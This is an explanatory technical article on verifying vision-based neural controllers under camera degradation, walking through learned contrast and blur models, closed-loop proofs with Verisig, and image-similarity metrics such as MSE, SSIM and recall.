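# Generative models for testing vision-based controllers under sensor degradation

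## Cameras, controllers and degraded images

A vision-based controller computes a machine's actions from camera images, usually with a neural network. Engineers have built such controllers to brake cars and to keep taxiing aircraft on a runway. The images are often worse than the engineers planned for because dusk lowers contrast, motion blurs the picture, and the sensor adds random noise. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator was investigating about 3.2 million Teslas after nine crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one from the trade site Electrek.

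Testing a controller in real fog is slow and dangerous. Recorded foggy images are safer, but they only partly test the controller, because its own actions should determine which image comes next. Engineers can instead train a small neural network that takes a clear image and a number for how bad the conditions are, and returns a degraded image. They can then place that network between a simulated camera and the controller and run the whole system.

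### A car that brakes on what its camera shows

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, study a car that must stop before it hits a stationary car ahead. Two numbers make up its state: the distance $d$ to the other car and its own speed $v$. Twenty times a second a camera delivers a small image (32 by 32 pixels). One neural network estimates the distance from the image, and another turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the motion of the same car, in metres and seconds, as

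$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u)$$

where the prime marks the value one step (0.05 s) later. The car therefore slows at 2.53 m/s² with no braking command and at 7.93 m/s² with a full one. The new distance produces a new image, the new image a new command, and so on. This cycle is the closed loop.

For a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that brakes fully from the first frame, the equations give a stopping distance of 14.6 m. If blur makes the obstacle look distant and the controller does not brake for one frame, the car needs about half a metre more. If the same misreading lasts for a second, which is twenty frames, the stopping distance grows to 23.9 m. Each misread frame leaves the car only 0.27 m/s faster than it should be, but the errors are all in the same direction, so they accumulate in the control loop.

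The loop can also correct an error. If the car brakes too weakly for a moment, the next image shows a closer obstacle and the controller can brake harder, unless it is already braking fully. The taxiing aircraft, Cai and colleagues' other test case, is a clearer example. Its controller estimates the offset $p$ from the runway's centreline and the heading error $\theta$, and sets the steering angle to $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$. If a bad image makes the aircraft drift off the centreline, the next image shows the new offset and the controller can steer back. Cai and colleagues computed the reachable set (all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states) for an aircraft that starts within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of the right heading. The set shrank from about 5,000 cells of their grid to 240 within 26 seconds. However, their images varied only modestly, and a controller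 that misjudged the offset in the same direction in every frame would settle off the centreline.

An image error therefore matters in some states and not in others. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) find the states where it can matter by analysing the system once as if its image classifier were always right and once as if it were always wrong. The states that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second form the "region of uncertainty". For the braking car at 15 m/s, if "always wrong" means that it never brakes, this region runs from 14.6 m to 44.8 m. Closer than 14.6 m, the car cannot stop in time whatever the image shows. Farther than 44.8 m, it comes to rest without a braking command. Average accuracy over a set of blurred images does not capture this distinction, which is a good reason to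 test in closed loop.

### The equations, and why the camera comes in two parts

A clean image is the image that an undegraded camera or simulator gives for a state. (A simulator is a program that computes the motion and also draws the picture.) Degradation is whatever makes the delivered image differ from the clean one, and severity, written $\delta$, is the number that sets how strong it is. With these terms, the system that Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out to test is

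$$x' = f(x, u), \qquad y = g_n(g_c(x), \delta), \qquad u = h(y).$$

The state $x$ is the distance and speed in the braking car example, and $f$ is the known law of motion. The function $g_c$ gives the clean image for the state, and $g_n$ turns that image into the degraded image $y$. The function $h$ includes everything between image and action, including the neural networks. For the braking car, $h$ also receives the true speed, which a single image does not contain. If the obstacle is 30 m away, $g_c$ produces an image of a car at 30 m in clear light, and $g_n$ washes it out. Then $h$ might estimate the distance as 34 m and brake a little less than it should, and $f$ gives the car's next state, which determines the next image.

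The clean part $g_c$ can be a geometric formula, the simulator itself, or a network that imitates the simulator's renderer. A network that produces images is a generative model, and it is a surrogate when it replaces the camera or simulator during testing or verification.

A surrogate that takes only the state as input can return only one image per state, but an obstacle at 30 m looks different to a real camera at noon and in the evening. Many generators therefore have latent variables, extra inputs that let one state yield many images. A severity is also an extra input, but the engineer defines its meaning beforehand, while the meaning of a latent variable is usually determined by training. Akinwande and colleagues object to ordinary latent variables for this reason, since a range of their values "corresponds to no clear range of conditions". They use the height of the sun instead.

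Waite and colleagues give several reasons for using separate clean-image and degradation models instead of a single network that maps state and severity to the degraded image. If geometry or a simulator already supplies the clean image, the training data need only teach the degradation. The parts are also interchangeable, so the same clean-image model can be used with a contrast model, a blur model, or both in sequence. And each network stays small. In their experiment with a simulated car on a hill, the degradation models were as small as one hidden layer of 50 neurons. Network size also limits what can be proved. When Akinwande and colleagues tried to verify the braking car with an image generator of 3.86 million parameters, the problem did not fit into the memory of an H100, a large data-centre processor.

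The split assumes that the clean image and the severity together determine the degraded image. This holds better for a dim scene than for glare, which depends on the sun's position. The split also treats severity as a free parameter. Waite and colleagues cite high driving speed as a reason to model blur, but the equations do not relate $\delta$ to $v$. Their general formulation lets severity change at every step, but their proofs treat it as an initial condition that stays fixed throughout a run. The proofs therefore do not cover a car that drives into fog partway through a run.

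### What "trained on clean images" means

Waite and colleagues remark that their degradation models were "only trained on canonical images", canonical being their word for clean. It would be easy to take this to mean that a network learned blur from sharp pictures alone. It did not, and could not have. Each training example has three parts: a clean image $c_i$, a severity $\delta_j$, and the degraded version $t_{ij}$ of that same image at that severity. Training adjusts the network to make

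$$\sum_{i,j} \ell\big(g_n(c_i, \delta_j),\; t_{ij}\big)$$

small, where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images pixel by pixel. Clean images are the inputs and degraded images are the targets. "Trained on clean images" is a statement about the inputs only.

The degradation model therefore never receives an already degraded image during training. A blur model, for example, is trained only on crisp, full-contrast images. The output of a contrast model is a kind of input that its training did not include, and the sum above does not constrain how the blur model transforms it.

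Waite and colleagues trained their state estimator, the network that estimates the car's position from the image, on clean images, degraded images and images with both degradations at once. The phrase therefore does not describe the controller either.

Pairs are easy to get in a simulator, where the engineer renders a scene and then degrades it, but a foggy photograph taken on a real road has no matching clear image. If the engineer knows the state $x$ at which the camera took the photograph, $g_c(x)$ can supply that image, though any error in the estimate of $x$ carries over to it. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) describes a method that needs only one set of images in good conditions and another in bad conditions, with no matching between them. However, the method has no calibrated scale, because its $\delta$ consists of eight numbers drawn at random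 between 0 and 1, none of which is a measured amount of snow or fog.

### Test runs, searches and proofs

Once the degradation model is in the loop, engineers use its images in three ways that support quite different conclusions.

Testers can estimate how often the system fails under a chosen distribution of conditions by drawing a starting state and a severity of degradation at random, letting the loop run, and counting the failures. For the braking car, Cai and colleagues divided all combinations of distance (up to 60 m) and speed (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells and started 5,000 runs in each, fifty million in total. In 3,463 cells, at least one run ended in a collision. The other 6,537 cells were only candidates for safety, since a combination that leads to a collision could lie between the samples.

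Testers can also search for failures by choosing each new state or image to make a failure likely, though finding none does not prove that none exist. The search needs far fewer dimensions than the raw images have, because a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ different values. Dreossi and colleagues varied only three quantities in a road scene: the sideways position of a car, its distance and the brightness. Their results from 1,000 evenly spread samples included one isolated point where the classifier Inception-v3 missed the car, although it recognised the car at the surrounding points. Their method counts such a miss only if a simulation of the full control loop shows that it leads to a violation, such as a collision.

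A proof covers every case in a range. In the notation above, the claim is

$$x_0 \in X_0 \ \text{ and } \ \delta \in \Delta \;\Longrightarrow\; x_k \text{ is safe for every step } k,$$

with $X_0$ a set of starting states and $\Delta$ a range of severities. The software pushes whole sets of states and images through the loop instead of single ones. It rounds these sets outward to stay on the safe side, so the answer can also be "undecided". Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 of their candidate cells safe and left 3,868 open. Two years later Akinwande and colleagues settled the whole grid for the same generator, with 6,536 cells safe and 3,464 containing a collision. So nearly all the candidates really were safe, which speaks well of dense sampling on a problem with two state variables. It is less clear that this would carry over to systems with many more.

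Proof also needs a network in place of the camera more than the other uses do. For sampling, a simulator and a formula for blur would often be enough. A proof tool needs an explicit function it can bound, and as Cai and colleagues point out, no one can write down the set of all images with a car 5 metres ahead. A generator provides such a function, so the tool can bound the set of images it can produce for 5 metres. The guarantee then holds for the generator, and it applies to the real camera only as far as the generator is faithful.

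*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) distinguishes what sampling and worst-case work require of the generator. For sampling, real degraded images should be likely under the model. For worst-case work, the set of images the model can produce must contain a close match to each real one, however rare. A model can meet the first requirement and still leave out the rare image that causes a crash. A model can also produce images that no camera would deliver, and a search or a failed proof will readily return one as a counterexample. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) suggests inspecting each counterexample to see whether the tested network or the generator is at fault, which is sensible as long as there are few enough to inspect.

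### Where the method comes from

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced an aircraft's camera with a generator and joined it to the controller. The combined network had a handful of inputs instead of 128 pixels, so existing proof tools could handle it. The generator imitated ordinary runway images from a flight simulator and had no setting for bad conditions. Meanwhile, researchers working on image classifiers modelled bad conditions, but without a control loop. In 2020, two groups (Robey and colleagues, and Wong and Kolter) learned image shifts from data to train more robust classifiers. In 2022, Wu and colleagues attached such a model to a classifier and proved that the label stays correct across a range of blur, contrast or fog. Each proof covers the label of one image and doesn't model a controller's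 action or the image that follows. In December 2023, Waite and colleagues put the learned degradation inside the closed loop. Three of them (Robey, Hassani and Pappas) had worked on both the 2020 paper by Robey and colleagues and the 2022 paper.

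## Learning contrast and blur from clean images

Waite and colleagues tried out learned degradation on mountain car, a standard exercise for controllers that learn by trial and reward. A weak car starts at rest in a valley and has to reach a goal on the right-hand hill. Its state is a position $p$ between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity $v$ between −0.07 and 0.07. One step of its motion is

$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v + 0.0015\,u - 0.0025\cos(3p)$$

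where $u$ is the thrust, between −1 and 1, and the cosine term is gravity. Between $p = -0.31$ and $p = 0.31$ gravity outweighs even full thrust, so a car that starts near the bottom (between −0.6 and −0.4) cannot drive straight to the goal at 0.45. It has to back up the left hill first and gather speed on the way down. The original exercise gives the controller the exact position. Here the position has to come from an image.

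### The training images

The simulator draws the scene as a colour picture of 400 by 600 pixels. Waite and colleagues enlarged the car, converted the pictures to greyscale and shrank them to 20 rows by 30 columns, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This cut each image from 720,000 numbers to 600. The track is 1.8 units long, so one column covers about 0.06 units. If the shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, a network can estimate the car's position to within less than a column's width, because the greys along the car's edges change as the car moves within a column.

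The dataset contains 82,000 images, 41 for each of 2,000 evenly spaced positions: one clean, 20 with altered contrast and 20 with blur. The severities are evenly spaced from 0.3 to 2.0 for contrast (steps of about 0.09) and from 0 to 0.3 for blur (steps of about 0.016). No image has both degradations.

### The contrast rule

For contrast, Waite and colleagues used a ready-made function from Pillow, the maintained version of the Python Imaging Library. According to Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageEnhance*, the function computes the mean grey level $m$ of the whole picture, makes a solid image of that grey, and blends it with the original. Pillow's *Image Module* gives the blend as the first image times $1-\alpha$ plus the second times $\alpha$. With the solid grey as the first image and $\delta$ in place of $\alpha$, each pixel $y$ becomes

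$$(1-\delta)\,m + \delta\,y \;=\; m + \delta\,(y - m).$$

Suppose the mean is 0.6, a light pixel is 0.8 and a dark one is 0.2. At $\delta = 0.3$ the pixels become $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.66$ and $0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. The gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.18, and the picture looks washed out. At $\delta = 2$ the same pixels become 1.0 and −0.2. Black is 0, so the function clips −0.2 to 0, as the documentation page *ImageChops blend* describes for factors outside the usual range.

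The clean image is at $\delta = 1$, and moving $\delta$ in either direction degrades it. Values below 1 reduce contrast without clipping any pixels, so the change can be undone exactly apart from rounding. Values above 1 increase contrast and can lose information through clipping. For example, at $\delta = 2$ with a mean of 0.6, every pixel darker than 0.3 turns black and every pixel brighter than 0.8 turns white, which erases the differences among the pixels in each group.

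In a rebuild, an engineer can apply the contrast before or after shrinking the picture and get nearly the same result, as long as no pixels clip. Above 1, clipping makes the order matter, because averaging clipped pixels is not the same as clipping their average. Waite and colleagues do not say which they did first.

### The blur rule

The blur has nothing to do with Pillow. Waite and colleagues add up three clean images,

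$$0.5\,g_c(p-\delta) + g_c(p) + 0.5\,g_c(p+\delta),$$

and normalise the sum so that its values lie between 0 and 1. They do not explain how they normalise. The weights add up to 2, so dividing by 2 is the obvious choice, and it returns the clean image at $\delta = 0$. Stretching each picture until its darkest pixel is 0 and its brightest is 1 would also fit the description, but then the contrast could change along with the blur.

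They call the result "a canonical image with a lighter overlay of left and right shifted images", but the formula shifts only the car's position, so the hills are the same in all three images and stay sharp. The car appears three times, once at half strength in its true place and once at quarter strength on each side. Each copy has the height and tilt that the slope gives it at that position. If the car has brightness 0.2 on a white background and the copies do not overlap, the middle one has brightness 0.6 and the outer ones 0.8.

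An optical blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so it softens the hills as well as the car. Motion blur in a real camera smears a moving object continuously along the path it covers while the shutter is open. The three-copy rule resembles either blur only when $\delta$ is small enough for the copies to overlap. At $\delta = 0.3$, each outer copy is a sixth of the track, or five columns of the small image, away from the car, which needs more than four steps to cover that distance at top speed.

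The rule also leaves the average position of the three copies at $p$, because the outer two are equally faint and equally far away on either side. The blur would therefore hardly affect a network that in effect finds the middle of the dark pixels. This symmetry fails near the ends of the track, where one copy falls outside the picture. On the right, that starts at $p = 0.3$, which the car has to pass on its way to the goal.

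### The networks and their losses

The complete loop contains four networks at a time, since either the contrast model or the blur model sits between the clean-image model and the state estimator. All the networks are fully connected, so every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. The last column of the table gives the number of adjustable parameters, calculated from the layer sizes.

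| Network | Input | Hidden layers | Output | Training loss | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-image model | position | 50 and 100 units, tanh | 600 pixels | binary cross-entropy | 65,800 |
| Contrast model | 600 pixels and $\delta$ | 50 units, tanh | 600 pixels | binary cross-entropy, weight decay | 60,700 |
| Blur model | 600 pixels and $\delta$ | 50 units, tanh | 600 pixels | binary cross-entropy, weight decay | 60,700 |
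| State estimator | 600 pixels | three of 20 units, tanh | position | squared error | 12,881 |
| Controller | estimated position, true velocity | two of 16 units, sigmoid | thrust | taken over from earlier work | 337 |

With one degradation model in place, the loop has about 140,000 weights and biases.

Tanh and sigmoid are smooth S-shaped curves, with tanh running from −1 to 1 and sigmoid from 0 to 1. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

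The clean-image model trains on 2,000 pairs of a position and the simulator's image for it. Each degradation model trains on 40,000 examples made from the simulator's clean images. In the loop, however, the degradation model gets its clean image from the clean-image model instead of the simulator, so small errors in that image pass into the degradation model.

Binary cross-entropy scores each pixel separately. If the target is $t$ and the network's output is $y$, the loss is

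$$\ell(y,t) = -\,t\log y - (1-t)\log(1-y).$$

The formula comes from yes-or-no classification, where $t$ is 0 or 1 and $y$ is the predicted probability of a yes. Here $y$ is a pixel's brightness, and the target $t$ can be any grey value between 0 and 1. The formula still works because its slope in $y$ is $(y-t)/(y(1-y))$, which is zero exactly when $y = t$, so the best output for any grey target is that same grey.

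However, even a perfect output has a loss above zero. For the pixel that should become 0.66, a perfect output has a loss of 0.641 and an unchanged 0.80 has a loss of 0.694, so only the difference of 0.053 measures the error. Washed-out images have a higher minimum loss than crisp ones because their pixels are closer to mid-grey. Anyone who rebuilds the models and sees the training loss level off well above zero can compare it with this minimum before adding more units.

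Unlike squared error, cross-entropy penalizes an error more when the target pixel is close to black or white. An output of 0.45 for a target of 0.50 raises the loss 0.005 above the minimum for that target, while an output of 0.90 for a target of 0.95 raises it by 0.017, although both are off by 0.05. Every pixel has the same weight in the total loss, whether it belongs to the car or to empty sky.

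The logarithms in the loss are defined only for outputs strictly between 0 and 1, so a plain tanh would not work on the last layer. Waite and colleagues do not say which activation they used there. A sigmoid is usual with this loss, and rescaling a tanh to the range from 0 to 1 also gives a sigmoid, since $(1+\tanh z)/2$ equals the sigmoid of $2z$. They also do not report the optimiser, the number of training passes or the strength of the weight decay, so anyone rebuilding the model would have to find these by trial.

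### What fifty hidden units can draw

A degradation model with one hidden layer of 50 units is very small for 600 pixels. Assuming a sigmoid $s$ on the output, one can write it as

$$g_n(y,\delta) = s\Big(T_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{50} a_j\,T_j\Big), \qquad a_j = \tanh(w_j\cdot y + c_j\,\delta + b_j).$$

Each $T_j$ is a fixed pattern of 600 numbers, set during training. The clean image and the severity determine only the 50 amounts $a_j$. The output is therefore always a mixture of the same 50 patterns added to a fixed background $T_0$, squashed into the range from black to white.

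Such a network cannot copy an arbitrary image, because a layer of 50 units cannot carry 600 independent pixel values. At $\delta = 1$ the contrast rule returns its input unchanged, so the network would have to copy the image to match it. That would take a layer of 600 units, giving the model about 720,000 weights and biases, twelve times as many as it has now.

It can work for mountain car because the clean images differ only in the position of the car. Most pixels show sky or hill in every image, so their correct output depends almost entirely on $\delta$, and a few hidden units can supply it for all of them. The remaining units have to handle the pixels that the car crosses. The car moves through about thirty columns, so 50 patterns look like enough for a decent picture, with few to spare. This argument is rough, and the measured errors are needed to judge whether the pictures are good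 enough.

Contrast and blur require different operations from the tanh units. The contrast rule leaves everything in place but multiplies $\delta$ by a brightness. A tanh unit adds its inputs and cannot multiply them, but two units together can approximate a product, because $(s+\delta)^2 - (s-\delta)^2 = 4s\delta$ and a curved section of tanh is close to a parabola. The approximation holds only over a limited range, so there is no reason to expect the network to be accurate at $\delta = 0.1$, although the formula is still valid there. Clipping also adds a sharp corner, which a smooth network can only approximate with a rounded one.

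Blurring is harder for a model than fading a picture because the model has to draw copies of the car where the input shows none. The model is not given the car's position, so its hidden units must compute it from the pixels and then add the right patterns at a distance $\delta$ on both sides.

Both networks therefore handle a much narrower range of images than the rules they imitate. If there were a second car on the hill, the contrast formula would fade both cars correctly, but the contrast network might erase or smudge the second one because it was never trained on images with two cars.

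The approach also quickly becomes computationally demanding as images grow. At the simulator's full 400 by 600 pixels, even in greyscale, a model with the same 50 units would have about 24 million weights and biases. That is six times the size of the generator that was too large for Akinwande and colleagues' hardware, though they used a different proof tool.

### Why learn a rule that is already known

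Pillow can compute the contrast exactly in one line. One reason to train a network to approximate it anyway is Verisig, the tool Waite and colleagues use to prove that the car reaches its goal. According to the CV of Ivanov, the senior author, Verisig takes as input a model of the machine's motion as a hybrid system (equations that can switch between modes), a neural network in a standard file format, and the property to prove. It focuses on fully connected networks with smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid. Verisig does not take a simulator's drawing code, so the clean-image model has to be a network, and a degradation model of the same kind can then be added directly to the chain.

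For these two rules, however, the tool's limits are a weaker reason than they seem. The state estimator begins by taking 20 weighted sums of the pixels. If $W$ holds the weights, then as long as nothing clips,

$$W\big(m + \delta(y-m)\big) = \delta\,Wy + (1-\delta)\,m\,W\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is an all-white image. The contrast comes down to multiplying 20 numbers by $\delta$ and adding 20 others, which are simple polynomial operations. Verisig already relies on polynomial approximations with error bounds, so a tool of this type could in principle handle the formula directly. The blur would need no network of its own either, since it is an average of three outputs of the clean-image model. Clipping is the real obstacle. Above $\delta = 1$ each of the 600 pixels may or may not clip, and a tool that follows every case separately soon has too many.

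*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) presents a verifier that describes the possible changes to an image explicitly, as geometric transformations, instead of learning them from data. It uses these transformations to compute outer bounds on the reachable sets. This seems the better choice when the degradation can be written down, because the proof then doesn't depend on the accuracy of a second network.

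The stronger reason to learn degradation from data is that most real degradation has no formula. Waite and colleagues intend the degradation model to learn from data recorded in the real environment, and they describe mountain car as "purely synthetic". Contrast and blur are useful test cases because a rule can produce the true degraded image for any position and severity. This lets the researchers measure the network's error, which would be much harder with fog.

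The mountain car exercise is rather easy practice for fog because it supplies a matching clean image and an exact severity for every example. Waite and colleagues' general description of the problem assumes only a set of states and the measurements taken there, with no severities. Photographs from a real foggy road lack matching clean images, and someone using them would have to measure the fog separately or infer its strength from the pictures, a step that mountain car does not test. The results therefore show that a tiny network can imitate a smooth degradation (one that changes little between nearby states) when the labels are perfect, but not how well it would do with estimated positions and severities.

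### From the degraded image to the thrust

The state estimator turns the 600 pixels into one number. Its last unit is a tanh, which Waite and colleagues rescale so that the estimate always lies on the track, between −1.2 and 0.6. Even an unusable image therefore yields a valid position, and nothing in the output indicates that the image was unusable.

The estimator trains on all 82,000 images and on another 100,000 that combine contrast and blur. The learned degradation models, not the two rules, produced these combined images, with the output of one model fed into the other, so anyone rebuilding the pipeline has to train those models first. More than half of the estimator's training images therefore come from the generators it is later used to evaluate. This training may make it less sensitive to the generators' flaws than an estimator that had not seen their images, which could make the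 agreement between generated and true images look somewhat too good, especially for the combined degradations.

Waite and colleagues took the controller from earlier work by Ivanov and others, who had trained it on exact positions and velocities and proved that it reaches the goal with a reward of at least 90 from any start between −0.59 and −0.4. Reaching the goal earns 100 points and each step subtracts $0.1u^2$, so a reward of at least 90 allows at most 100 steps at full thrust. Waite and colleagues did not retrain the controller for estimated positions, and it still receives the true velocity.

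Suppose the car is at rest at $p = -0.5$ and the contrast is 0.3. In one pass through the loop, the clean-image model draws the scene, the contrast model fades it, and the estimator returns a position, perhaps −0.48. The controller combines this with the velocity of 0 and chooses a thrust. Full thrust to the right would give a new velocity of 0.0013. The car would not have moved yet, because the new position depends on the old velocity, so the thrust would first affect the image two steps later. As with the braking car, one misread frame has little effect. Even if it flips the thrust from full right to full left, the velocity changes by 0.003, about 4 per cent of top speed.

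### Later versions and code

The 2023 paper seems to have remained a preprint. Waite and colleagues submitted it to the 2024 conference on Learning for Dynamics and Control, but its public record still shows only the 11 December 2023 version, with no link to code. Ivanov's list of refereed papers, which runs into 2025, does not include it. Verisig is publicly available.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a published conference paper, uses the same car and controller. The contrast and blur rules are also unchanged, but the images are 400 by 600 pixels, and the state estimator is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The network is trained on 1,000 images, with one clean image and nine versions at different contrast levels for each of 100 positions.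 The test runs add blur, which was absent from training, at $\delta = 0.005$. This is a sixtieth of the strongest blur used in 2023, or less than two columns of the larger image.

The 2025 paper by Waite and colleagues drops the learned image generators. It records the estimator's errors in simulated runs and derives a bound that should hold over a whole new run with 95 per cent probability. The proof tool then works with the bounded error instead of pixels. Waite and colleagues write that proof tools scale poorly to individual pixels and that the real-world validity of learned image models "remains in question". An extended version, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), keeps the approach and repeats the doubt. This doubt comes from inside the project, since Waite and Ivanov,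 two of the five people behind the 2023 paper, co-wrote both 2025 papers.

The University of Florida links to a code repository for the 2025 conference paper. The repository is a sensible first place to look for the blur's normalisation step, but the 20-by-30 generators would have to be rebuilt from the description in the 2023 paper.

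## Checking generated images against the simulator

A proof obtained with generated images applies to the simulated car only if the controller would act much the same way on the simulator's own images. To check this, engineers pick a state $x$ and a severity $\delta$ and make two images: the simulator's image $y$, degraded by the known rule, and the generated image $\hat y = g_n(g_c(x),\delta)$. They can compare the pixels, feed both images to the state estimator or the controller and compare the outputs, or run the whole loop once with each kind of image and compare the trajectories. Comparisons later in the loop are more relevant to safety, but their results depend more on the particular controller.

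### Pixel error

For images of $N$ pixels, the mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 .$$

Many papers convert the mean squared error (MSE) to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). When brightness runs from 0 to 1, PSNR is $-10\log_{10}\mathrm{MSE}$, so it carries no additional information.

Suppose the mountain car covers six of the 600 pixels, three across and two down, with brightness 0.2 on a white background. Different mistakes in the generated image then give these errors:

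| Mistake in the generated image | Wrong pixels | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Car one column off | 4 | 0.0043 |
| Car missing | 6 | 0.0064 |
| Whole image too dark by 0.08 | 600 | 0.0064 |
| Car two columns off | 8 | 0.0085 |
| Car three or more columns off | 12 | 0.0128 |

An image with no car has a lower pixel error than one with the car drawn two columns from its true place, although an estimator could get a usable position only from the second. The error stops growing once the drawn car and the true car no longer overlap, so an offset of three columns gives the same error as one of twenty. Similarly, if a small network trained on pixel error cannot place the car exactly, a faint smear can give a lower loss than a sharp car slightly out of place.

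Pixel distances can be too lenient, but Waite and colleagues object that they can also be too strict. A model may put a fault in the pixel next to the right one, which raises the error but may leave the system's behaviour unchanged.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within a small window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(y,\hat y)=\frac{(2\mu_y\mu_{\hat y}+C_1)(2\sigma_{y\hat y}+C_2)}{(\mu_y^2+\mu_{\hat y}^2+C_1)(\sigma_y^2+\sigma_{\hat y}^2+C_2)} .$$

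Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{y\hat y}$ is the covariance of the two images. The usual constants are $C_1=0.01^2$ and $C_2=0.03^2$ for brightness between 0 and 1. The software slides the window across the picture and averages the results. Identical images score 1.

The constants prevent division by zero in flat areas, but they also make the index less sensitive to errors when contrast is low. If the brightness in a window has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the generated pattern has the same mean and deviation but no correlation with the true one, the score is 0.15. If both images fade to 0.3 of their original contrast, the score rises to 0.67, although the pattern is just as wrong. Mean squared error has the same defect, since every difference shrinks to 0.3 of its size and the squared error to 0.09 of its original value. Better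 scores at higher severities are therefore not evidence that a contrast model is more accurate on faded images.

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, tested how well such scores predict what a driving network will do. They used two translation networks, CycleGAN and pix2pix, to make simulated road images look real, and saved each network at three stages of training. They scored the translated images against matching photographs and correlated the scores with the prediction errors of two driving networks. One detects vehicles in street scenes (about 1,000 image pairs), and the other steers a one-sixteenth-scale car around an indoor track (197 pairs). A useful score should correlate negatively with prediction error if high values mean similarity, as with SSIM, and positively if high values mean difference.

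| Image score | Expected sign | Vehicle detection, CycleGAN | Vehicle detection, pix2pix | Lane keeping, CycleGAN | Lane keeping, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | − | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| MSE | + | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.35 to −0.30 | 0.34 to 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| One-class segmentation | + | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

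For vehicle detection with pix2pix, images with larger pixel errors tended to give smaller detection errors. Even the best correlation for MSE, 0.45, accounts for only a fifth of the variation. The last row shows a score that Lambertenghi and Stocco built for the task. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the relevant class, vehicle or road, and the score compares the marks. Its correlation had the expected sign in all twelve cases, but the score is still a fairly weak predictor.

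*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) reports a more favourable result. It finds that the agreement between an object detector's outputs on real images and on images rendered from a reconstructed scene correlates clearly with every image score tested. The correlation was strongest for LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a trained network extracts from them, and FID, which compares the distribution of such features across two sets of images. Lambertenghi and Stocco also found a correlation of 0.64 between FID and the steering network's prediction error, but FID gives one number per set of images, and they had only six generator versions for each task. Image scores are probably good enough to reject a poor generator. They are much less useful for finding the individual images that would mislead a controller, which a worst-case proof depends on.

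### Recall: can the generator make this image at all?

The measures so far compare one true image with one generated image. A generator with latent variables can produce many images for the same state, so it is more sensible to ask how close it can come to the true one. Katz and colleagues define this distance for a true image $o_i$ taken in state $s_i$ as

$$d_i=\min_{z\in Z}\,\lVert o_i-G(z,s_i)\rVert_2 ,$$

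where $G$ is the generator and $Z$ the permitted range of its latent variables $z$. Recall at radius $r$ is then the fraction of true images with $d_i\le r$, and plotting it against $r$ gives a recall curve.

The true images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a camera on the right wing of a Cessna taxiing along a runway. The 10,000 sampled states place the aircraft up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30° off the correct heading, all on one 200-metre stretch. Each image was cropped, converted to greyscale, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels and shifted in brightness so that its average was 0.5. The brightness shift removes any uniform dimming before the image reaches the controller, but it does not correct a loss of contrast.

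The state (offset and heading error) does not include the position along the runway, so images of the same state can show a painted centreline dash or the gap between two dashes. Katz and colleagues gave the generator two latent variables, each between −1 and 1, to cover this variation.

Katz and colleagues trained their image model as a conditional generative adversarial network. Its generator turns a state and latent values into an image, and its discriminator receives an image with its state and estimates whether the image came from the simulator. The two networks train against each other, which makes the generator's images harder to tell from the simulator's. Convolutional networks work best for this, but most proof tools of the time needed fully connected networks with piecewise linear units. Katz and colleagues therefore distilled the large generator into a smaller one with four hidden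 layers of 256 units, or about 230,000 weights and biases.

They tried two ways of doing so. In the adversarial version, the small network trained from scratch against the discriminator that was already available. In the supervised version, it learned to reproduce the large generator's image for the same state and latent values, by minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert G_{\text{large}}(z_i,s_i)-G_{\text{small}}(z_i,s_i)\rVert_1-\lambda\,D\big(G_{\text{small}}(z_i,s_i),s_i\big)$$

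with $\lambda=0.007$. The second term gives a small reward for images that the discriminator $D$ rates as real.

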